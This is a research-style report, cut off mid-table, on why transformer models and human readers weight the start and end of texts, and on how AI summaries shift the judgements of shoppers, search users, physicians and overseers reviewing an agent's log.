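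An experiment could test these points by giving one-page summaries of real work to people who review such work for a living. Researchers would vary whether the most worrying item came near the top or the bottom, whether reviewers gave one judgement or rated each item, and whether the page stayed visible while they decided. They would also need to ask some reviewers, but not all, what they thought before reading, since being asked may itself encourage reviewers to adjust their judgement step by step. The summaries should also show when each item happened.

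Such an experiment would need far more people than most of those described here. Individual estimates in Qiao and Lagnado's second study had a standard deviation of about 23 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 340 reviewers for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. They would need fewer if each reviewer judged several summaries, some with the worrying item first and some with it last.

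## Whether models and people are biased by position for the same reasons

People recall the start and end of a word list best, and many language models rely most on the start and end of a long text. If the two biases had the same cause, research on human memory would help predict what a model will leave out of a summary, and a remedy that worked for people might also work for models. The cause is easier to trace in models because part of it is arithmetic.

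### How early text gains influence inside a model

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from across the text. A causal mask limits this information to the token itself and earlier tokens, so that during training the model cannot use the token it is learning to predict. The model predicts each new token from the information that has reached the last token in the text so far.

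Suppose a text has five tokens, and each gives equal weight to every token it can draw on. After one layer, the last token draws 0.20 from each of the five, so position makes no difference. In the second layer it averages the five again, but they are now mixtures. The first is still purely itself, the second is half token 1, the third is one-third token 1, and so on. The share of token 1 in the last position is now:

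(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 = 0.46

For token 2 the sum starts at 1/2, which gives 0.26. The other three tokens contribute 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry a token's existing content past the attention step and add it to the result:

new content = (1 − a) × old content + a × attention average

Here *a* is the share that comes from attention. The table shows how much the last position draws from each token.

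| Layers | Share from attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 24 | 5% | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

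With two layers and an even mix, the last token regains the largest share of the weight and the curve becomes a lopsided U. Over 24 layers, the same mix puts almost all the weight on token 1. The curve stays U-shaped in a deep model only if each layer keeps most of the old content and adds a little from attention, as in the bottom row.

### From five tokens to real models

The pull towards the start does not require equal attention weights. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a network with only causal attention, the influence of every token except the first shrinks exponentially as layers are added. The proof assumes that the network's weights stay within bounds, and it relies on standard attention giving every permitted token a weight above zero. Limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens slows this shift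 towards the start but doesn't stop it.

Positional encodings, the signals that tell a model how far apart two tokens are, can pull the other way. One common kind lowers a token's attention score by a fixed penalty, m, for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues showed that the most influential token then lies roughly this far back:

distance = number of layers / (e^m − 1)

With a penalty of 0.5, the peak is about 15 tokens back after 10 layers and 31 after 20. A stronger penalty moves it towards the end of the text, and more layers move it towards the start.

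These proofs leave out residual connections, and they predict that a very deep model would draw almost entirely on its first token, which trained models don't do. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) included residual connections in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. For ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, they estimated the share of each layer's output that comes from attention, and used it to predict how much each position influences the last one. They then measured the actual influence by calculating how strongly a small change in each token would affect the model's prediction.

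To compare the two curves, they calculated how far, as a fraction of the text's length, the predicted influence would have to move on average to match the measured influence. This distance averaged 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half mix, and 0.09 for the estimated shares. In the five-token example, an even mix over many layers also does little better than having no residual connections. Most of the tests used texts of 256 tokens, hundreds of times shorter than a day's log, and some used 2,048.

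The models in that study had all been through training, so their curves could reflect what they had learned. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a U-shape for a network with random weights. Such a network has no reason to prefer one token to another, so its attention is close to the equal weighting in the example. For a long text and H layers of attention alone, the influence of a token at position x, where 0 is the start and 1 the end, is:

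influence = (ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer this equals 1 everywhere. With two layers it is 2.3 a tenth of the way through the input, 0.69 halfway through and 0.11 nine tenths of the way through. Residual connections add a spike at the last token. Chowdhury compared the theory with an untrained 24-layer version of the model Qwen2-0.5B, and the predicted and measured influences had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the positional encoding barely changed the curve.

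Chowdhury calls the middle a "dead zone" whose influence shrinks factorially with depth. This is true of the formula above, but residual connections let information skip most of the attention steps, so the middle loses less influence. In the untrained network, the highest influence was about 100 times the lowest, a far smaller gap than the factorial would suggest for 24 layers.

Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues claim that influence on a prediction measures how accurately a model retrieves a fact. The theories also explain the right side of the U less well than the left. Residual connections favour only the final token, and the last token before a model starts its summary usually belongs to an instruction or to a marker that opens the reply. The passed tests at the end of the database agent's log come before that token, so any advantage they have must come from positional encodings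 or training.

### What training can and cannot change

Training can't remove the causal mask, which prevents a model's internal representation of step 1,500 of the log from including information from a warning about missing customers at step 2,400. The model can connect the two only when it processes the warning or later tokens, by drawing on its representation of step 1,500.

Ordinary training also seems to leave the average influence curve in place. In the fully trained Qwen2-0.5B, Chowdhury found that the ratio between the highest and lowest influence had grown to about 1,000. Training spread the last token's advantage over roughly the final 10% to 15% of the text, which could give events near the end of a log more influence. It also produced sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents. Chowdhury argues that influence stays low in the middle partly because the training signal for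 using that part of the text is weak. However, this evidence comes from one small model and from standard training with no special emphasis on the middle.

Targeted training can make facts in the middle of an input easier to retrieve. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows the model Hunyuan-A13B through additional training on long texts. At first, in inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model had the most trouble retrieving planted facts located 30% to 80% of the way through. This weakness shrank substantially as training continued.

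The two findings are compatible. A model needs to give weight to a fact in the middle of a text only when that fact is relevant, and this barely changes the average over many texts. Average influence can therefore still follow a U-shaped curve when accuracy is nearly the same at every position, as it is for several recent models in question-answering tests. Summarizing is harder because the model has no question it can use to identify the relevant facts.

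A rival account is that models learn the curve from what their training requires. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Some had to repeat the whole list in any order, and others only the last one to seven words. Models trained to repeat the whole list recalled nearly everything but usually started from the beginning, while those trained to repeat the last words did better on later words. When trained on both tasks, two versions of GPT-2 produced a U-shaped curve. A larger Llama model still recalled almost every word, but now started from either end of the list.

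In the first result, the models recalled the middle almost perfectly, which suggests that the architecture doesn't make it inaccessible. But architecture did affect primacy. An older type of network that also processes text from left to right showed primacy on the whole-list task, while T5, in which every input token can draw on every other, did not. Salvatore and colleagues concluded that recency follows directly from tasks that reward recent information, while primacy requires both a task that demands recall of everything and left-to-right processing.

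Wu and colleagues also found that training data mattered. They trained small networks to find the label that matched an item in a list. When the correct item was always first or last during training, networks with positional encodings did best at both ends and worst in the middle. This U-shape did not appear when the correct item was equally likely to be anywhere. Together, the studies suggest that the architecture biases models towards the start, and that the training data and task largely determine whether this bias becomes a serious weakness.

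### The human causes

Rehearsal, the usual explanation of primacy in human recall, follows similar arithmetic. Suppose that after hearing each of five words, a person silently repeats one of the words heard so far, chosen at random. On average, the first word is repeated 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 times, or 46% of the total. The other words receive 26%, 16%, 9% and 4%. These are exactly the shares in the two-layer example, because in both cases an early item has more chances to be used again. Real rehearsal is less random than this and real attention is less uniform, but the similarity is in the mechanism as well as the shape of the curve.

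Recency is a weaker match between models and people. In people, it depends on short-term memory and fades after a distraction such as counting backwards. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, tried something similar with GPT-J, an early open model, by giving it a list of facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then filler that repeated "Humpty Dumpty", then a sentence about Paul to complete. Recall was very poor with no repetitions, improved up to about ten, then slowly declined. Human short-term memory doesn't improve with a delay of this kind. As Janik points out, the model has the whole preceding text available at once, so it doesn't have to retain any of it over time.

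People and models could still have similar reasons for their biases at a more general level. Salvatore and colleagues draw on a view in psychology that forgetting is an adaptation. Researchers have found in news articles and emails that information used recently is more likely to be useful again soon, so it makes sense for it to be easier to recall. Theoretical work also suggests that starting from the beginning is the best strategy for someone who has to remember a whole list. If this is right, people and models show similar curves because they have faced similar demands, even though the mechanisms differ.

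These explanations of memory do not account for order effects in judgement, which psychologists attribute to anchoring on the first item, adjusting too much for the latest one, or reinterpreting evidence to fit a coherent conclusion.

All three concern what the evidence means to someone who is forming an opinion. The causal mask works the same way whatever the text says, so it can't correspond to any of them. The closest parallel to anchoring would arise when a model writes down an early conclusion, which then becomes part of the text it draws on for everything that follows.

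### Memory tests given to models

Janik's main experiment placed 20 facts in a list and tested each position 150 times. GPT-J's recall was U-shaped for facts about possessions, jobs and homes. Pythia models of widely varying sizes all showed primacy, but only some showed recency. The smallest showed no recency effect, although it used the same kind of positional encoding as the others. Janik took this as a sign that models learn recency, and suggested that they learn human-like patterns from human writing, because people structure their texts to suit their own memories.

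The later work makes human writing look less important. An untrained network already favours the start, and Salvatore and colleagues trained their models without any ordinary sentences. Janik noted that the ideal test would be an equally capable model with a different internal design. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports U-shaped recall in Falcon Mamba 7B, which doesn't use attention. The curve can therefore arise without causal attention, but human writing isn't necessarily the cause, because Mamba also processes text from left to right.

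Newer models show no serial position curve with short lists. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 lists of 12 words and asked whether particular words had appeared. It recognised the listed words perfectly at every position, as did small Mistral and Llama models. The contrast with people is weaker than it looks, because the human curve that Cao and colleagues use for comparison comes from recall, and people's curves are usually flatter in recognition tests. We also can't tell from perfect scores which positions would suffer if the task were harder.

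A harder test in the same study found a different weakness, which was that GPT-4.1 confused facts that shared items. The model read 980 invented pairs, each linking an object to a location, and then judged 1,960 pairs, half of them false recombinations of items it had seen. It almost always accepted the true pairs. It also accepted 17% of the false ones when each object and location belonged to only one pair, and 53% when each belonged to 20. People also become less accurate when the same item appears in many facts. If a log mentions the same few tables hundreds of times, a model could recall that a deletion happened but attribute it to the wrong table.

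Models and people may be more alike in this sort of interference than in their position effects. Psychologists consider it a major cause of human forgetting. In Janik's tests, adding ten facts about the same people reduced GPT-J's recall far more than adding meaningless filler did, and it eliminated the model's recency effect. Similar material also caused most of the difficulty in the more recent tests that hid a maths problem among other maths problems.

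Current models hardly resemble people on ordinary memory tasks. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models scored near the maximum. All nine could repeat 20 digits without a mistake, while people managed 6.9 on average. Telling the models to imitate a person with a limited memory had little consistent effect on their scores.

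When the models imitating people did make mistakes, the mistakes differed from people's. On the digit task, 87% of the models' incorrect answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models often reproduced the whole sequence with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely did. After getting one digit wrong, people also got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the models. The models therefore put errors in the middle, where a textbook serial position curve has them, but did not reproduce how people forget.

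### Judgement tests given to models

Asch's experiment on first impressions is one of the best-known demonstrations of primacy in human judgement. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted it for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 200 pairs of job candidates, both candidates had the same six traits, but one description listed the three good traits first and the other listed the three bad ones first. The models first chose which candidate to interview, then rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5.

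| Model | Task | Favoured good traits first | Favoured bad traits first | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Choose one | 65.5% | 31% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Choose one | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | Rate separately | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rate separately | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rate separately | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

In the first task, GPT-4o refused to answer in the remaining 1.5% of cases, and Claude refused every time, pointing out that the candidates were identical. Gemini's even split doesn't show whether order affected its choices. The order of the descriptions in each pair was random, so a model that always chose candidate A would also have produced a roughly even split.

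In the second task all three models leaned towards recency, the opposite of what Asch found in people, and GPT-4o changed direction between the tasks. People's order effects also depend on how the experimenter asks for the judgement, but the similarity is loose. Asch's participants described their impression of a person rather than choosing or rating job candidates. Newer models replaced these long ago, so the directions in the table may not hold for current ones.

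Work on medical diagnosis uses newer models and more realistic evidence. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) converted published case reports into 1,050 sequences averaging about 26 observations each. After each observation, a model could wait for more evidence or choose a final diagnosis from ten options. The researchers marked the point at which the evidence ruled out every option but one, then rearranged only the observations before that point.

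This changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Much of the change may be unrelated to how the models weighed the evidence, because a model that answers early has seen different observations in the two orders and can reach different conclusions without any bias. Cases in which a model waited for sufficient evidence in both orders are more telling. The probabilities it gave to the ten diagnoses were very similar across the two orders, yet the outcomes still often differed.

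The family physicians in the earlier experiments kept their diagnosis open until the last item, and the order of the items changed the probabilities they stated. In the models, by contrast, order seems to have had more effect on whether and when they committed to an answer than on their probability estimates. This is a reason for overseers to be wary of a model that reads a log in stages and can raise an alarm or approve the work at any point.

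Longer reasoning did not help. Seven models using it submitted a diagnosis too early in 94% to 99.7% of cases. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, turning it on raised the share of early diagnoses from 25% to 97% and lowered accuracy from 71% to 29%. By contrast, written reasoning had nearly eliminated position effects when recent models looked for one document among 20. Reasoning may help a model find a fact but also make it more likely to settle on an answer too soon.

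*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which copies of GPT-4o played a paediatrician and several specialists who shared one child's medical record. The disputed diagnosis was that an infection had triggered sudden psychiatric symptoms. The paediatrician agent's belief in this diagnosis depended on the order of the specialist visits, and the rheumatologist had the most influence when seen early. Early notes influenced later reasoning less when they were hidden from the record, a pattern that looks much like anchoring.

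The order of the visits also changed the evidence, because the specialists requested tests whose results later agents could see. Moore and colleagues ran each of the six orders three times on a single case. The simulation illustrates how an early note could shape everything an AI team writes afterwards, but it can't show how often that happens or whether real doctors would react the same way.

### How far the likeness holds

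The table separates human memory from human judgement, since the two have different causes.

| | Models | People recalling a list | People judging evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What position affects | Which parts of the input the model uses, and sometimes its verdict | Which items people remember | How much weight each item gets |
| Usual direction | Often both ends, but it varies with the model and task | Both ends; recency fades after a distraction | Often recency, sometimes primacy |
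| Longer material | The weak spot can grow or move | People recall a smaller share | Dense text seems to produce more recency than short lists |
| Effect of reasoning | Helps in simple searches; led to hasty diagnoses | Rehearsal favours early items | Judging after every item often strengthens recency |
| Can the reader go back? | Yes, but the model encodes early text without knowing what follows | No | Usually, if the page stays in view; the benefit is largely unmeasured |

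The causes of position bias in models and people seem most alike for primacy in memory, where both a transformer and a person rehearsing a list have more opportunities to reuse early items. The similarity is much weaker for recency, and there is little sign of it in judgement, where models have favoured different positions on nearly the same task. A finding about human readers is therefore a reason to test a model for the same bias, but it doesn't predict the result. For example, a company that learns its reviewers give too much weight to the last item they read would still have to test its summariser to find out which part of the log it neglects.

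These differences also limit how well a language model can stand in for a busy reviewer when a company tests summary layouts, though using one would be far cheaper than recruiting people. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the model would remember more than a person does and make different mistakes. When they used models to predict which of two invented biographies people would remember better, even the best combination of model and method was right less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached that accuracy only when the researchers made the model condense each text into four short notes and answer from those alone.

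## What happens when people read an AI summary before or after its source

Most experiments on order effects compare items of the same kind, such as the testimony of two witnesses, so they don't show whether a summary has more influence when people read it before its source. An experiment with shoppers tested this directly. Its relevance to oversight depends on whether people who have a summary also open the source, and on whether professionals behave as shoppers do.

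### Four products, two sources

In the preregistered study *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 US adults to judge four products they might buy for a friend: a camera, a dog lead, a changing table and bin bags. Participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four individual reviews, and then the other. After each stage, they rated their attitude to the product and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales.

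The researchers randomly chose which source each person would read first and kept that order for all four products. Each source could be positive or negative, and everyone saw all four combinations, so the summary and the reviews agreed about two products and disagreed about the other two. The reviews were real. Positive ones had four or five stars and negative ones had one or two, but participants saw only the text. The summaries came from Amazon, and the researchers edited them by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each. For example, the camera's autofocus is fast in one version and slow in the other.

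The measure of influence is the change in a person's rating just after they read a source:

influence = (rating after the source − rating before it) × direction

The direction is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one, so a score above zero means the person moved towards the source. Someone who rates the camera 4 after the description and 2 after a negative summary moved two points towards the summary.

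On average, people's attitudes moved 0.64 points towards the summary, and their likelihood of buying moved 0.605 points, but the shifts varied widely. The table gives the shifts in attitude that the study's statistical model implies. The figures for likelihood of buying are nearly the same.

| | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
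| Positive summary | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

A negative summary read first had by far the most influence. The scale may partly explain why negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. A seller's description probably leaves most people favourable, and someone who starts at 4 can rise by only one point but fall by three. The scale can't explain why summaries had less influence when read second, because the same limits applied to the reviews, which moved people about equally in either position. In about half of all cases, the summary didn't change the rating.

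### Whether the first source kept its advantage

Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchored people's judgement and that only the reviews could displace an anchor. They report that the results support their prediction that final judgements would agree more with whichever source came first. But they measured how much ratings changed just after each source, which can differ from how much the source affected the final judgement. If someone rates the camera 4 after the description, 2 after a negative summary and 4 again after positive reviews, the summary gets an influence score of 2, although the final rating is the same as if the person had never read the summary.

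The planned test of order has a further problem. It averages the shifts towards both sources, then compares people who read the summary first with people who read the reviews first. If people always favoured the first source, the summary would gain influence when it came first and the reviews would lose it, so the two changes would tend to cancel out. The average was 0.25 points higher when the summary came first, as one would expect if the summary gained 0.5 points by coming first and the reviews neither gained nor lost. The result therefore shows an advantage of position for summaries only, which the team also found when it looked at each source separately.

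The published results allow a rough estimate of the final judgements. Whichever someone reads first, the summary or the reviews, can contradict only the description, so any effect of disagreement between the two must come from the one read second. On that assumption, the average shifts in attitude are as follows.

| Source | Read first | Read second, sources agree | Read second, sources disagree |
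|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reviews | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

When the sources disagreed, people who read the summary first moved 0.9 points towards it and then 1.7 points back, a net move of 0.8 points towards the reviews. People who read the reviews first moved 1.1 points towards them and then 0.5 points back, a net move of 0.6 points towards the reviews. The difference is too small to mean much in such a rough calculation, but it is no evidence that reading the summary first had a lasting effect on people who then read the reviews.

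This reassuring result may depend on the procedure, because participants rated each product at every stage, and step-by-step judgement can itself favour later evidence. An overseer who reads a summary, then the record, and gives only one verdict at the end might keep more of the first impression. The experiment had no group that gave only a final rating, so it didn't test this.

The materials also made the disagreement between summary and source unusually easy to notice. One negative review of the camera opens with an instruction, in capitals, not to buy it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Amazon's own summaries are more measured than most of the edited ones. A real summary would rarely contradict its source on nearly every point. A summary of an agent's log, for example, is more likely to be right about almost everything but leave out one deletion.

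### Whether people noticed the summary's influence

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. Reviews ranked highest, with an average rank of 1.33, compared with 2.31 for the description and 2.36 for the summary. Participants ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in about 28%. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance. They suggest that warnings about AI's reliability may not help, because these participants already distrusted the summary and it influenced them anyway.

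The underlying figures are slightly inconsistent. In about 5% of cases, people ranked the summary higher although the reviews had changed their ratings more, so they must have been right to rank it higher in about 10%. In another 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had changed their ratings more. By this count, the summary had the larger effect in about 38% of cases, rather than 28%. The paper may have treated ties differently in the two calculations, and ties were probably common because so many ratings didn't change.

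A gap of either size is weaker evidence of unawareness than it seems, because a source can be helpful without changing someone's rating. Someone might lower their rating from 4 to 2 after reading a negative summary, then leave it at 2 after finding that four customers report the same faults. The measure counts the whole shift as the summary's influence, but the person can still reasonably say that the reviews helped more, since they confirmed a claim the person had no other reason to trust. People also had some insight into what had changed their ratings. They tended to give better ranks to the sources that had changed their rating more, though the correlations were modest (about 0.22 to 0.25).

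Still, the result is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts. In the Home Office pilot, officials told interviewers that the AI summary had not influenced their decisions and could not, because it didn't replace any stage of the process. They may have been right, but officials can't report an influence they haven't noticed, and a summary could change how they read the transcript even if every stage of the process is kept.

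### One-sided summaries of balanced search results

A second experiment is closer to the problem of a summary that leaves things out. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most pages also had a summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from those same results and was told to stress only the benefits or only the harms.

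The summary added no information to the page, but people who saw a summary of the benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary. A summary of the harms lowered ratings by 0.40 points. The harm summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while the benefit summaries had no significant effect on either when the team tested them separately.

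Where the summary appeared mattered less than whether it appeared at all. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.26 points for harms, which was significant, and by 0.15 for benefits, which was not. The move made no significant difference to intentions or policy support. Xu and colleagues interpret the effect on attitudes as anchoring, but they did not control the order in which people read the page, and more people may simply read a summary at the top than one in the middle.

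More worryingly for an overseer, the balanced search results shown on the same page didn't cancel out the effect of the one-sided summary. In *First Impressions*, by contrast, the reviews overrode a summary they contradicted. The shoppers had to read the reviews as a separate step and then give a new rating, while people viewing the search page could skim it and couldn't click on any result. Half of this second group finished the whole study in under five minutes. Showing readers the source may therefore protect them much less than having them read it.

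### How often readers open the source

Data from ordinary web searches suggest that most people stop at the summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results page. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when there was a summary, compared with 15% when there wasn't. They were also more likely to end their browsing session when there was a summary (26% against 16%).

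Google shows these summaries more often for some kinds of search, such as questions, and people may want less further reading after a simple question. The differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but an observational study can't rule out other explanations. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a two-week experiment with 1,000 users, which also found that the summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results and increased the number of searches that ended without a click.

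*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that in a randomised experiment on the *Washington Post*'s search page, people who came to read behaved differently.

| Next action after a search | Without an AI answer | With an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an ordinary result | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened a source cited in the answer | 0% | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
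| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

The share of searches that led directly to an article fell only from 53% to 46%. Readers with AI answers also searched 29% more often, so each read about 6% more articles in total. Readers on the newspaper's own site presumably want articles, whereas many people on Google want a quick fact.

Smaller studies fall between these results. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 participants clicked on an average of 3.8 results with AI summaries and 4.7 without, but the difference was not significant in such a small sample. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) tested several chatbots that cite sources. Users hovered over or clicked on the references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots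 whose references were less accurate, so it is poor evidence that readers have checked the references.

These figures affect how to interpret the shopping experiment, because its participants could not skip the reviews. By the rough estimates above, a summary that contradicts its source shifts people 0.9 points toward the summary, and reading the source then shifts them 1.7 points back. If people react as the participants did, the average shift still favors the summary when fewer than about half of them open the source. The lasting influence of reading a summary first may come mainly from people who don't open the source.

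### Professionals with the record in front of them

Physicians have more reason than shoppers to check the source, but they also rely heavily on summaries. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians 19 questions about the heart-failure history of each of eight patients. For some patients the physicians had only the health record, and for others they also had an AI summary that listed its source notes. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, although the full record was available.

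The physicians answered 86.7% of questions correctly with access to a summary and 88.1% without, which is not a significant difference. They used the summary alone for 83% of questions about past heart procedures but for only 28% of questions about reasons not to prescribe a common class of heart drugs, perhaps because they knew where a summary was likely to fall short.

The design favoured the summaries in one respect, because the team had built them around a fixed list of facts that matter in heart failure and the questionnaire also asked about heart failure. A physician who couldn't find an answer in the summary knew to open the record, but an overseer approving an agent's work has no list of questions to check the summary against. *Verifiable Summarization* shows that relying on a summary can be sensible when it covers the right topics, but it doesn't test whether physicians would notice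 an unexpected omission.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is the main fault in AI summaries of clinical notes and is harder to detect than invented content. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a clinician who received a well-written AI discharge summary from another hospital. It listed the drugs the patient had started but didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or mention whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician noticed these omissions because they knew from experience what the summary should have included, but a reviewer new to the field might have missed them.

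Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, followed 22 clinicians at a New York health system who had volunteered to use AI summaries of patients' earlier notes in everyday practice. Five (22.7%) reported that they sometimes skipped full-length notes because of the summary. Clinicians rated 444 summaries, marking 19% as too short or missing important information and 3% as inaccurate. One inaccurate summary stated that a patient was not taking blood thinners when the patient was. Clinicians who skip the notes are less likely to notice either kind of fault, so the true rates could be higher.

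Other professionals use the summary as a guide to the source. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 16 health professionals a year of invented data on patients' activity, sleep and blood pressure. Many read the AI summary first and then looked at the charts to confirm it. This is better than not checking, but someone who only looks for evidence supporting each sentence will find false statements and miss omissions. Checking can also strengthen a mistaken belief, as Recchia and colleagues found even among people who knew the AI was sometimes wrong.

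### What accountability changes

Shoppers choosing a camera for an imaginary friend lose nothing if they are wrong, but an overseer may have to explain a decision to a manager, a court or a patient's family, which could make them check more. In a small pilot, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians who remained responsible for AI-drafted reports felt obliged to verify everything, even though the drafts were highly accurate. The paper calls this an accountability paradox, because checking everything uses up the time the AI was supposed to save.

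That level of care may not last. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, cites a workshop held by Britain's medicines regulator, where delegates described a "reliance bias" in which clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. This is practitioners' opinion rather than a measurement, but it is plausible, and the pilot would have been too early to detect it. A reviewer who has approved 200 sound summaries has learned, correctly, that checking rarely finds anything, but the next summary may still fail to mention a deletion.

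Experts also resist AI advice more often than one might expect from the results on shoppers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's error too readily, in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it made the pathologists' answers follow the AI's errors more closely. The pathologists were responding to a specific suggestion about a case they could examine for themselves. Readers of a summary have no such suggestion to resist, because the summary determines which facts they see.

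There is even less evidence from law. No published experiment appears to have tested whether judges, lawyers or asylum officials decide differently when they read an AI summary before the file instead of after it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 US federal judges reported using at least one AI tool in their judicial work. The Home Office pilot did not vary the order. Officials who used its summaries as a refresher read them after the source, the order in which summaries had less influence on shoppers.

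The size of the shifts in *First Impressions* is unlikely to carry over to overseers, since it depends on the products, the rating scale and the exaggerated summaries. The correction that came from reading the source may not carry over either, because four short reviews that openly disagree with a summary are much easier to take in than a log of several hundred pages with one troubling line at step 1,500. An overseer who reads only the first and last pages of the log could become more confident in a summary that omits the deletion.

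The weak effect of positive summaries on shoppers is also weak evidence that such summaries are safe in oversight, where the dangerous summary is usually the reassuring one. If a reviewer already expects to approve the work, a summary that leaves out the deletion does harm by leaving that expectation unchanged. A measure based on shifts in opinion would record its influence as zero.

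## Whether the two effects compound or cancel

A model can underuse part of a record, and a reader can give too much weight to part of the summary. When both happen, the reader's bias may add to the model's or undo some of it. No published experiment appears to have measured both effects together, from record to decision, so we have to infer the answer from separate findings about models and readers.

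*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether the two effects compound or cancel. It is the published version of the study that scored how often summaries favour the start of a text, and it adds a test with readers. In that test, described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The university and the paper both describe this as 32% more likely, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

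This experiment follows a text from source to summary to decision, but the researchers didn't vary the position of anything. They also chose examples in which the summary had sharply changed the review's tone, which can happen for reasons other than position. The preprint by Alessa and colleagues includes a tablet review that opens with praise and ends with the buyer returning the tablet. GPT-3.5's summary kept the return and most of the complaints, and changed the tone from neutral to negative. A model that neglected the end of the review would probably have made the summary more positive than the review.

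### Multiplying two weights

A simple model makes the question more precise:

final weight of an item = chance that the summary includes it × weight the reader gives to its place

Suppose a record contains six equally strong items about an agent's work. Items 1, 2, 5 and 6 are favourable, and items 3 and 4 are unfavourable. The reader's overall impression is the balance between them:

balance = (favourable weight − unfavourable weight) / total weight

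If every item has the same weight, the balance is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, the fair value. Suppose the model is most likely to include the first and last items, the summary keeps the order of the record, and the reader gives most weight to the two ends of the summary.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | + | + | − | − | + | + |
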